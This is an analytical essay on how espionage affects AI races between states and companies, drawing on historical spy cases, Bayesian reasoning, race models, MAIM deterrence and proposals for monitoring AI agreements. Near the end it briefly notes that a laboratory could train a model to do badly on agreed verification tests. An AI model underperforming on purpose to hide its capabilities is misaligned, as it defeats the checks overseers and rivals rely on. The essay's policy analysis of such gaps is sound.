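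Even a surprising discovery should make a rival seem more hostile only if hostile rivals do what was discovered more often than others. Suppose one rival in twenty plants an agent in the prime minister's office, and hostile rivals do it no more often than others. Finding such an agent would be surprising, but it wouldn't be evidence that the rival is hostile.

It also matters how sure the government was beforehand:

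| Chance of hostility before the discovery | After it, if 80% of non-hostile rivals spy | After it, if 20% of them spy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a trusted ally) | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 53% | 82% |
| 95% (a sworn enemy) | 95.5% | 98.8% |

Discovering even an unexpected spy barely changes opinions of a close friend or a sworn enemy. The bottom row is the case GAA's critic had in mind, where the stakes have already made the rivals enemies. A discovery can do real harm in the middle row. The Soviet Union of 1945, a wartime ally that many officials already distrusted, belonged somewhere near that row.

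Real discoveries also reveal unexpected details. A government may be certain that spies have infiltrated it and still be shocked to learn that one of them ran the department that hunts spies. GAA's exception for an unsuspected spy in a sensitive role applies here.

### When a discovery should pass quietly

A discovery can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. Khrushchev had known about the U-2 flights for four years, and the Paris summit still collapsed. So a spy case should blow over only if the victim learns little about its rival's intentions and also has no strong reason to retaliate. Five conditions make that more likely:

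- Both sides spy. A government that spies on countries it has no wish to harm knows from its own conduct that peaceful states do this.
- The target is a usual one. Almost every state would like to read its rivals' diplomatic messages, so an attempt to do so does not single out the dangerous ones.
- The method is familiar. States have always recruited informants, but an intruder who could also shut down a power station is more alarming.
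- The damage has a limit. A victim that can change its codes or send the spies home has less need to get even.
- The two governments can settle the matter quietly, before newspapers and legislators demand a response.

The conditions about reciprocity, targets and methods keep the two rates in the Bayesian calculation close together. The other two conditions, limited damage and quiet, affect how the victim responds even if it has learned nothing.

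### Spying between allies

In November 1985 the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, an analyst in American naval intelligence, outside the Israeli embassy in Washington. Pollard had sold Israel enough classified documents to fill a small room. Few Americans expected an ally to have a paid informant inside naval intelligence, though paying informants is a familiar method. The damage was also hard to limit, because the case was public from the start and nobody could be sure who else would see the documents. A judge sentenced Pollard to life in prison in 1987.

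The United States formally made Israel a major non-NATO ally in the same year, even though most of the conditions pointed to a bad outcome. This may be because hardly anyone in Washington thought Israel might be an enemy (the top row of the table), and one spy, however surprising, could not change that. Israel also apologised, called the operation unauthorised and closed the unit responsible.

American intelligence officials stayed angry about Pollard's spying. They opposed his release for decades, and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, threatened to resign in 1998 when President Clinton considered it. Pollard served 30 years. A spy case can leave two governments as friendly as before while the agencies that have to trust each other with secrets stay bitter.

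The American monitoring of Angela Merkel's mobile phone met more of the conditions. A head of government's conversations are an obvious target for any intelligence service, and a victim who discovers the monitoring can protect future conversations. But the German public had not expected it from the United States, and the press revealed it in October 2013, amid the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA, the American eavesdropping agency. Merkel protested to President Obama and said publicly that friends should not spy on each other.

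Germany then asked for an agreement that neither country would spy on the other, and the United States declined. In July 2014, after investigators identified two more suspected American informants, Germany told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave, a severe step between allies. But in the same months, the two governments were coordinating sanctions against Russia over Ukraine. German newspapers also reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had recorded at least one call by Hillary Clinton when she was secretary of state, which made it awkward for Berlin to insist that allies shouldn't spy on each other.

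These cases are reassuring about allies, but allies have a common enemy or interest that gives them a reason to get over a quarrel. The cases are weak evidence about whether the United States and China would do the same.

### The expulsions of 1971

On 24 September 1971 Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials for spying and barred another 15, who were abroad, from returning. No Western government had ever expelled so many Soviet officials at once.

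Britain's security service had known for years that many of these officials worked for Soviet intelligence, and there were too many to follow. Alec Douglas-Home, the foreign secretary, had twice written privately to his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, to complain, without result. The new element was the defection that month of Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer from a department that prepared sabotage inside Britain in case of war. The condition about familiar methods does not cover that kind of activity.

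Britain expected Soviet spying but still acted against it, so a government that expects spies won't necessarily tolerate an unlimited number of them. But the expulsion limited the damage, because it removed much of the Soviet network in one day and left Britain with little more to punish. Moscow retaliated against only 18 Britons.

Détente, the easing of Cold War tensions in the 1970s, continued. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons. Britain and the Soviet Union were both parties to the four-power agreement on Berlin that took effect in early June, and both signed the Helsinki accords on European security in 1975.

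The expulsions may still have harmed Britain, whose relations with Moscow stayed cold for about two years. Détente continued, but it depended mainly on Washington, Moscow and Bonn, and Britain could not have stopped it. The four powers had also signed the Berlin agreement three weeks before the expulsions, so the hardest bargaining was over. The case suggests that a public spy scandal need not wreck negotiations that the main parties want. It is weaker evidence that exposing spies does no harm to the country that exposes them.

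### Spying for security and spying for profit

States disagree about which targets count as usual. The United States accepts that states spy on one another's governments and armed forces, but it objects when a state steals commercial secrets and hands them to its own companies. A directive Obama issued in January 2014 lets American agencies collect foreign commercial information to protect national security, but not to help American firms compete.

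American officials have sometimes applied this distinction calmly to spying against their own government. In 2015 they discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office, including the background checks of people with security clearances. The breach did serious harm to American intelligence, but James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and added that the United States would have done the same if it could.

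The United States responded differently to commercial theft. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking the steelworkers' union and American companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. The officers were never likely to stand trial. The United States used the charges to tell China that it would not treat commercial theft as normal spying.

The distinction suits the United States. A country whose companies lead in most technologies has little to gain by stealing commercial secrets, for the same reasons that a leader gains little from spying on a laggard. The Chinese state owns many of the country's largest firms and regards economic strength as part of national security, so the distinction looks more arbitrary from Beijing. Snowden's documents also showed that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, and Huawei, the Chinese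 maker of telecommunications equipment. American officials replied that they did not pass what they learned to American companies, but outsiders could not verify this.

The American distinction between spying for national security and stealing commercial secrets is particularly hard to apply to advanced AI. The weights of a leading model are a company's most valuable commercial secret, and they may also be among a country's most important military assets. If China stole them, it could call the theft ordinary spying for national security, while the United States could call it commercial theft on an enormous scale. Both would be applying the distinction correctly, because the same weights can be used for either purpose.

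### The Obama–Xi agreement

In September 2015, while American officials were openly discussing sanctions, Xi Jinping accepted the distinction. He and Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement didn't restrict other spying, so a repeat of the theft from the personnel office would not have violated it.

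The best-known measurement of what followed comes from *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by FireEye, an American security company that investigated intrusions for its customers. FireEye counted the networks that 72 groups it believed to be Chinese were breaking into each month. The number fell from above 60 in early 2013 to below 10 by May 2016.

That is a remarkable fall, but most of it came too early for the agreement to explain. FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. Several other things were happening then:

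- The Justice Department's charges of May 2014 had shown that American investigators could identify individual hackers.
- Xi was reorganising the Chinese armed forces and campaigning against corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients on the side.
- Some of the work was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were harder to detect.

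If the last of these is right, the real fall was smaller than FireEye's count suggests, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it noticed. CrowdStrike, a competitor, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had kept trying to break into American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the agreement. Most likely, careless, easily detected hacking fell a great deal, partly because of American pressure, and the agreement confirmed a decision Beijing was already coming to.

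It did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well outside the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with working with the Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies by hacking the firms that managed their computer systems. The prosecutors dated that campaign from about 2014, so some of the hackers may never have stopped. The renewed spying also coincided with the start of the US-China trade war. China may have returned to commercial spying because relations were already bad and it had less to lose, in which case the hostility came before the spying.

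An agreement like this makes spying rarer, but it also makes any spying that is discovered more alarming. Suppose that 90% of hostile rivals and 80% of others stole commercial secrets before the agreement, and that 60% and 10% do so afterwards. Take a government that thinks its rival is as likely to be hostile as not, and then catches it stealing. By Bayes' rule, it should now put the chance of hostility at 86%, compared with 53% before the agreement. Anyone who proposes a similar pact for AI has to judge whether the drop in theft would be worth the greater alarm when somebody breaks it.

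### What companies put up with

Companies expect competitors to hire their staff, and courts in California, where many AI companies are based, won't enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a rival. Companies also expect competitors to buy their products and take them apart, which American trade secret law explicitly allows. Nearly every company does these things, so a manager who learns that a rival has done one of them learns almost nothing about the rival.

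Taking apart a purchased product is different from copying confidential files, bribing an employee or using a false identity to get in. Distillation resembles taking apart a purchased product, unless the buyer opens thousands of accounts under false names to do it.

The best-known quarrel of this kind began in 2016, when Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, left to found a company that Uber bought a few months later. Hiring an engineer was normal, but the project, by then a separate company called Waymo, became suspicious after a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled its own. Waymo found that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving, and it sued Uber in February 2017.

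A year later, on the fifth day of the trial, the companies settled. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, then worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its cars. Uber's new chief executive expressed regret but denied that any secrets had reached Uber's technology. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021. In May 2023 Waymo and Uber announced a partnership to let passengers in Phoenix order Waymo's driverless cars through Uber's app. They later extended it to Austin and Atlanta.

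Waymo had certainly not expected the theft, but two other things made peace possible. The settlement limited the damage and, because Uber paid in shares, gave Waymo an interest in Uber's success. More importantly, Uber had sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020. After that, the companies were no longer competing to develop self-driving cars, and Waymo needed passengers while Uber needed cars.

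In the race models' terms, enmity fell because the stakes changed, and the memory of the theft did not prevent this. That is consistent with the critic's view that the prize matters far more than the spying. It is less reassuring about AI, where no leading company seems ready to give up its main product and sell a rival's.

### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. By the end of the month, the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI.

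Both governments had some reason to expect an accusation like this. Both spy, and Ryan Hass, a national security official under Obama, told Wei (2026), in *Why Neither Trump Nor Xi Is Likely to Raise Nvidia*, that "both leaders are clear-eyed" about it. The alleged method, distillation, was also familiar. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about it since February, and according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the American government had made a similar accusation in April. Trump still visited Beijing shortly afterwards.

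At least one senior official also thought the damage was limited. On the day the agencies published their advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Bessent was about to negotiate with China and had a reason to play the matter down, but it is fair to say that a laggard can't get ahead by copying alone.

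Two conditions failed here, because the targets were private companies and the agencies chose to make the accusation public. The United States treats spying on private companies, which would include the alleged distillation, as off limits. The publicity forced China's foreign ministry to respond, and it told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". In the same statement, it called for the two countries to cooperate more on AI.

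About two weeks later, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

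Another spying allegation then tested the talks. In October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence believed China had recruited Alice Huang, a businesswoman, to gather information about Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and perhaps to influence its position on selling advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November over reports of an affair with her. China called the spying allegation unsubstantiated. Mollman, in *Trump Open to Nvidia's Huang Return, Doubts China 'Spy'*, noted that no public evidence showed that Jensen Huang had knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, or that Alice Huang had influenced Nvidia or American policy. Trump said he doubted she was a spy. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reported that Trump, citing the attorney general, said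 there was no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid these allegations. Bessent said afterwards that the two had not discussed them, and that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they had also agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain what those were. The official Chinese account included one line on AI safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called the military commitment "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two countries.

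The two governments still talked about AI after a public accusation of large-scale copying and then an apparent spy scandal at the world's most important chip company. This is evidence against the claim that discovering espionage makes cooperation impossible.

This example can't show that the accusations did no harm. Two days after the advisory, Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wrote that the two countries had said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt, perhaps that month. The accusation did not stop talks that were already planned, much as with the Berlin agreement in 1971. The governments also achieved little. Without the accusations, they might have settled what the incident channel was for, or they might have achieved just as little, since Trump had told the UN that week that the United States rejected any "globalist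 scheme" to control AI.

The calm also doesn't prove that the leaders already expected the spying. Trump wanted a successful visit, and told reporters beforehand that "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". A leader who was shocked by the spying might have kept quiet for the same reason.

We can learn even less from this sequence about the race models, because only the laggard's enmity matters in them and here the leader was the one complaining. The Chinese worry before the talks had little to do with spies. According to Thorbecke, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Finally, distillation is a mild way of taking from a rival, and nobody knows how Washington would have behaved in September if the agencies had announced the theft of a leading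 model's weights.

### Who had expected it

A government may expect to be spied on even when its voters and legislators do not. In November 2026 senior American officials said that Trump did not plan to confront Xi about the Nvidia scandal. That same week, members of Congress from both parties used it to press for tighter export controls, and several Democrats demanded an immediate halt to sales of advanced AI chips to China. Shaoyu Yuan, a foreign affairs scholar at New York University, said that those who wanted a harder line on China now had "a story with a name and a face", according to *Nvidia scandal puts US-China AI rivalry under spotlight ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

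Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Bremmer (2026), in *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, saw the rule as an attempt to calm the public outcry without antagonising China too much. If so, people who had not expected the spying pushed a government that may not have been surprised at all into a measure that hurts the laggard. The scandal's effect could easily be overstated, because The Straits Times had reported in September that the government was already considering such restrictions. Yuan also thought that the hawks in Congress had wanted stronger controls long before the scandal. As with the Gouzenko affair, it is hard to distinguish people who are shocked by a spy case from people who find the case useful.

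Companies can be as unprepared for espionage as voters are. An intelligence agency assumes that foreign services are after its secrets, but a young AI company may think of its competitors as former colleagues. If the company finds that a new employee was working for a foreign state, it may start to suspect everyone from that country. American universities did this, and it hurt them.

Expecting theft also doesn't by itself preserve the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a theft that halves the lead is just as dangerous whether or not anyone expected it. Expecting it might help a little, because the leader can guard its secrets better. But a leader that is sure it will lose half its lead will choose its precautions for the lead it expects to have left. If it starts with a lead of 0.4 and the enmity is 0.5, it sets its safety at 0.4 from the outset, and the risk of disaster is 60% even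 if no theft occurs.

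## What spying reveals about who is ahead

A spy who only reports how far a rival has got changes what the rivals believe about the lead, but not the lead itself. GAA counted such knowledge among the harms of espionage. The critic thought that a leader without this knowledge would have to assume the worst and skimp on safety. The model GAA relied on partly supports each view.

### Knowledge in the Armstrong model

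The formula Δ/e for the leader's safety assumes that both teams know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety, because dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score.

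With two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Top of the capability range (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Letting the teams see each other cuts the risk from 56% to 42% in the first row but raises it from 33% to 42% in the last row.

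A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the more capable it is, because a strong team will probably win anyway and has more to lose by neglecting safety. With two teams, its safety is its capability divided by 1 plus the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a leader with a capability of 0.9 that knows nothing about its rival sets its safety at 0.6, and the risk is 40%. If spies reveal each team's capability to the other, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Against a rival with a capability of 0.3, the lead is 0.6 and the leader chooses full safety. Against a rival with a capability of 0.8, the lead is only 0.1, so the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%.

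The leader becomes safer if it learns that its lead is more than e/(1 + e) of its own capability, where e is the level of enmity. That threshold is a third when enmity is 0.5 and a half when enmity is 1. Since the rival is equally likely to be anywhere below the leader, learning the size of the lead makes the leader safer in two-thirds of races at the lower enmity and in half at the higher one.

Good news also helps only up to a point, because safety cannot exceed 1. When enmity is 1 and µ is 2, a leader with a capability of 1.8 already sets its safety at 0.9. Discovering a long lead can add at most 0.1, while discovering that the rival is level removes the whole 0.9. So knowledge does harm on balance in the last row, even though good and bad news are equally common. It does harm in the second row too, because leaders are already fairly careful without it when µ is 2.

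These results weaken both sides' arguments. GAA concluded from the model that risk is greatest when projects know about each other, but that is false in the first row. The critic wanted someone to find out how far along the rivals were, but also thought the stakes had already made the rivals near-total enemies. When enmity is that high in this model, knowing a rival's progress either makes little difference or increases the risk. The critic's case for spies would be stronger if enmity were moderate.

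Total ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell when cutting corners would change the result. Suppose that enmity is 1, µ is 2 and both teams are fully safe, so each expects to win half the time. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it also adds one percentage point of risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal, so the team has no reason to lower its safety.

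In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this condition, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their models constantly, so they know much more about where they stand, and would still know it if they kept spies out. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns of the table. Those columns assume that both teams are equally well informed, but in a real race one side may have much better spies.

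### Adding luck to the race

In the Armstrong model the team with the higher score always wins, so when two teams are level, a tiny cut in safety decides everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores of two states (capability minus safety, as before), the first state wins with probability

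exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead matters. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

More luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners improves a state's odds less. This helps most when the states can see each other. The danger then comes from close races, where a slightly higher score improves a state's odds most, so luck weakens the temptation to cut corners most there. States that can't see each other become careful more slowly as luck increases. Public knowledge is therefore safer than secrecy unless small leads decide the race. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the switch comes when m is about 6.

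Even in a very decisive race, letting teams see each other's capabilities can add little risk. With the same enmity and µ but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether or not the teams have this information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell what extra effort would achieve. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. If AI follows this pattern, a spy's report on a rival's position does the most good early in the race and is most dangerous near the end, when news that the two sides are level could make both drop their precautions.

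Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as many new AI models are. But luck still matters a good deal if a new training method can suddenly help a lagging developer catch up.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but the German effort had stalled before the American one was properly under way. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The scientists who continued never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail.

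A good spy in Berlin might therefore have slowed the race, but when the Americans did learn the truth, it had little effect. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that the Germans had given up. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then, the United States wanted it for the war against Japan and as an advantage over the Soviet Union. Learning that a rival has dropped out slows a project only if its leaders are still hurrying because of that rival.

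During the "missile gap" scare, the United States again raced against a rival whose strength it had overestimated. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds within a couple of years. The scare ended in 1961, mainly because of photographs from the first American spy satellites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, also reported that the Soviet missile force was small. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true totals that year at 40 American intercontinental missiles and 4 Soviet ones.

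Some suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Events after 1961 make this doubtful. The United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after learning that it was ahead. Exposure also left the Soviet Union in a worse position. In October 1961 a senior American defence official publicly described how far ahead the United States was, and a year later Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba. Some historians think he wanted a quick way to make up for a weakness that was now public.

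The missile gap also fits the model poorly, because both countries already had intercontinental missiles by 1961 and were competing over numbers. The race to launch the first satellite fits better, because learning of a rival's progress sped it up. President Eisenhower had not treated the American programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried and put its own satellite in orbit within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as a close race that became riskier once both sides could see how close it was.

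Both superpowers nevertheless came to value satellite observation enough to protect it. In their 1972 arms treaties, they promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which included spy satellites, and not to deliberately hide missiles from them. Both continued to punish people who sold weapon designs, but they could permit satellites because a satellite could count missile silos without revealing how to build a missile.

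### A deterrence plan that needs good eyesight

Some AI strategists want rivals to watch each other in a similar way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance. For this to work, each power must know roughly how far the others have got. The plan's steps of escalation begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, and then to open cyberattacks and physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues hope inspections will eventually help too, and cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

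Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but new algorithms can matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. A breakthrough might come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. The work is also spread across many laboratories, which makes it harder to monitor, and a government that fears sabotage has good reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

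It would be harmful either to miss a rival's real bid for dominance or to mistake a harmless project for one. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistaking it for a rush to build superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that the warning signs appear in 90% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, a government would correctly identify 45 bids, miss 5, and raise 95 false alarms. If it attacked whenever it saw the signs, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

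In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They argue that governments will spy and prepare sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings, graduated responses and ways of checking. They also expect the most dangerous stage, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves, to last months or years, which would leave time to react.

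This answers the charge that their plan creates the problem, but it does not show that governments could see well enough for the plan to succeed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes the related criticism that the plan's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. A vague picture of a rival is enough for a government that only wants to plan its own research, but deciding whether to sabotage a data centre requires a much clearer one.

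The plan also conflicts with GAA's advice to protect the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other", but if foreign agents can easily sabotage a laboratory, they can probably steal from it too.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a dilemma for anyone who wants the United States to race for superintelligence in a well-guarded national project. If spies can get in, rivals may keep pace by stealing the research, but keeping spies out may lead rivals who expect to end up at America's mercy to attack the project before it finishes.

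Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this problem. First, rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing for it, and the United States would have no reason to race either. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Third, rivals might believe they could still win, but the race would then have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

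There may be a middle case, in which a rival steals some of the secrets and falls gradually further behind, but stays hopeful enough not to attack. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy it and try to put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research that China's spies were collecting.

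The dilemma is worst under the arrangement that GAA thought would avoid the need for spies, in which everyone knows how capable each project is but nobody knows the others' techniques. The leader can then see its lead and take its time, but the laggard can also see the lead and can't close it by copying. If the laggard thinks that losing would threaten its survival, seeing the lead clearly could convince it to attack.

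Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should hold back, and spying on who is ahead could help them do so. They describe a game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%.

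On those numbers, even a poor spy service could provide enough reassurance. But the result depends heavily on the payoff from mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back. Governments that expect great benefits from winning and little danger from the technology would need much better intelligence before they stopped racing.

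### Can spies watch without stealing?

Some signs of progress reveal almost nothing about methods. A satellite can photograph a data centre under construction, and analysts can estimate its computing power from its electricity supply and cooling equipment. This evidence shows how much computing a project could do, but not how well it uses its chips. To estimate that, a spy has to learn how efficient the rival's algorithms are, and detailed information about this may also reveal how to copy them.

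Test results are better evidence of position. If a spy learns only that an unreleased model has passed a certain test, the laggard finds out where the leader is without learning how it got there. Companies publish many such results themselves, but usually not until they release a model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this delay by letting firms see one another's internal progress only after a lag. Spying on position is most useful for learning about that progress before the lag ends.

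Spying on test results is hard to separate from stealing secrets, because the same people and computers often hold both. An employee who can run an unreleased model may also know how the company trained it, and a hacker who reaches the results may be close to the weights. Arnold describes a "fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets. The victim can't tell which the intruder intends, and may mistake a search for test scores as preparation for theft or sabotage.

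Spies could measure a rival's missile forces without stealing the technology, but with AI this works only from a distance. Governments could tolerate satellites, energy estimates and purchases of publicly available models, since none of these requires entering a laboratory. The more accurately a spy measures a rival's progress in AI, the harder it is to avoid also learning how the rival achieved it.

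### Could agreed disclosure replace spies?

GAA's critic asked how anyone would arrange honest disclosure. Inspections are one answer, but they can expose what the host wants to protect, and the Baruch Plan faced the same problem. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare mainly because inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying without revealing so much that they endanger its security.

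Researchers disagree about whether governments can monitor one another's AI without seeing inside the models. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think they can't do this for general AI models, because civilian and military uses look alike and proper checks would require access to algorithms and training data. Sarah Kreps is more hopeful, because published tests and evidence of computing use could let governments follow one another's progress without that access. She thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead.

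These views are compatible if the agreement is narrow enough. Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies most strongly to rules on how countries use AI, because AI is used throughout their economies and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman propose checking only for the largest projects, which need enormous data centres already visible to satellites. They admit that checking would become much harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

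A laboratory could also disclose its position without showing anyone its training methods. An outside tester could run agreed tests on its best unreleased model and publish only the scores, which would tell rivals roughly where it stood. But the laboratory could submit a weaker model, or train its model to do badly on the tests. Rivals would still need a whistleblower or a spy to find out whether it was hiding a better one.

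*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would set up a body to monitor AI development. The body would rely mainly on its members' intelligence services for key information, especially about countries that had not signed, and would have to convince those services that it could protect their sources. Even then, the paper warns, governments might struggle to detect a secret project.

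The need for spies may also grow over time. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries to pause, deterring a secret advance gradually takes more monitoring. Once the monitoring costs one of the countries more than it gains from cooperating, it no longer has a reason to stay in. Cheaper monitoring postpones this point, and intelligence services already watching the other side for their own reasons might provide some of it at little extra cost. The agreement can't last as long when the countries are more evenly matched, so theft that narrowed the lead would leave less time for any agreement the spies were helping to monitor.
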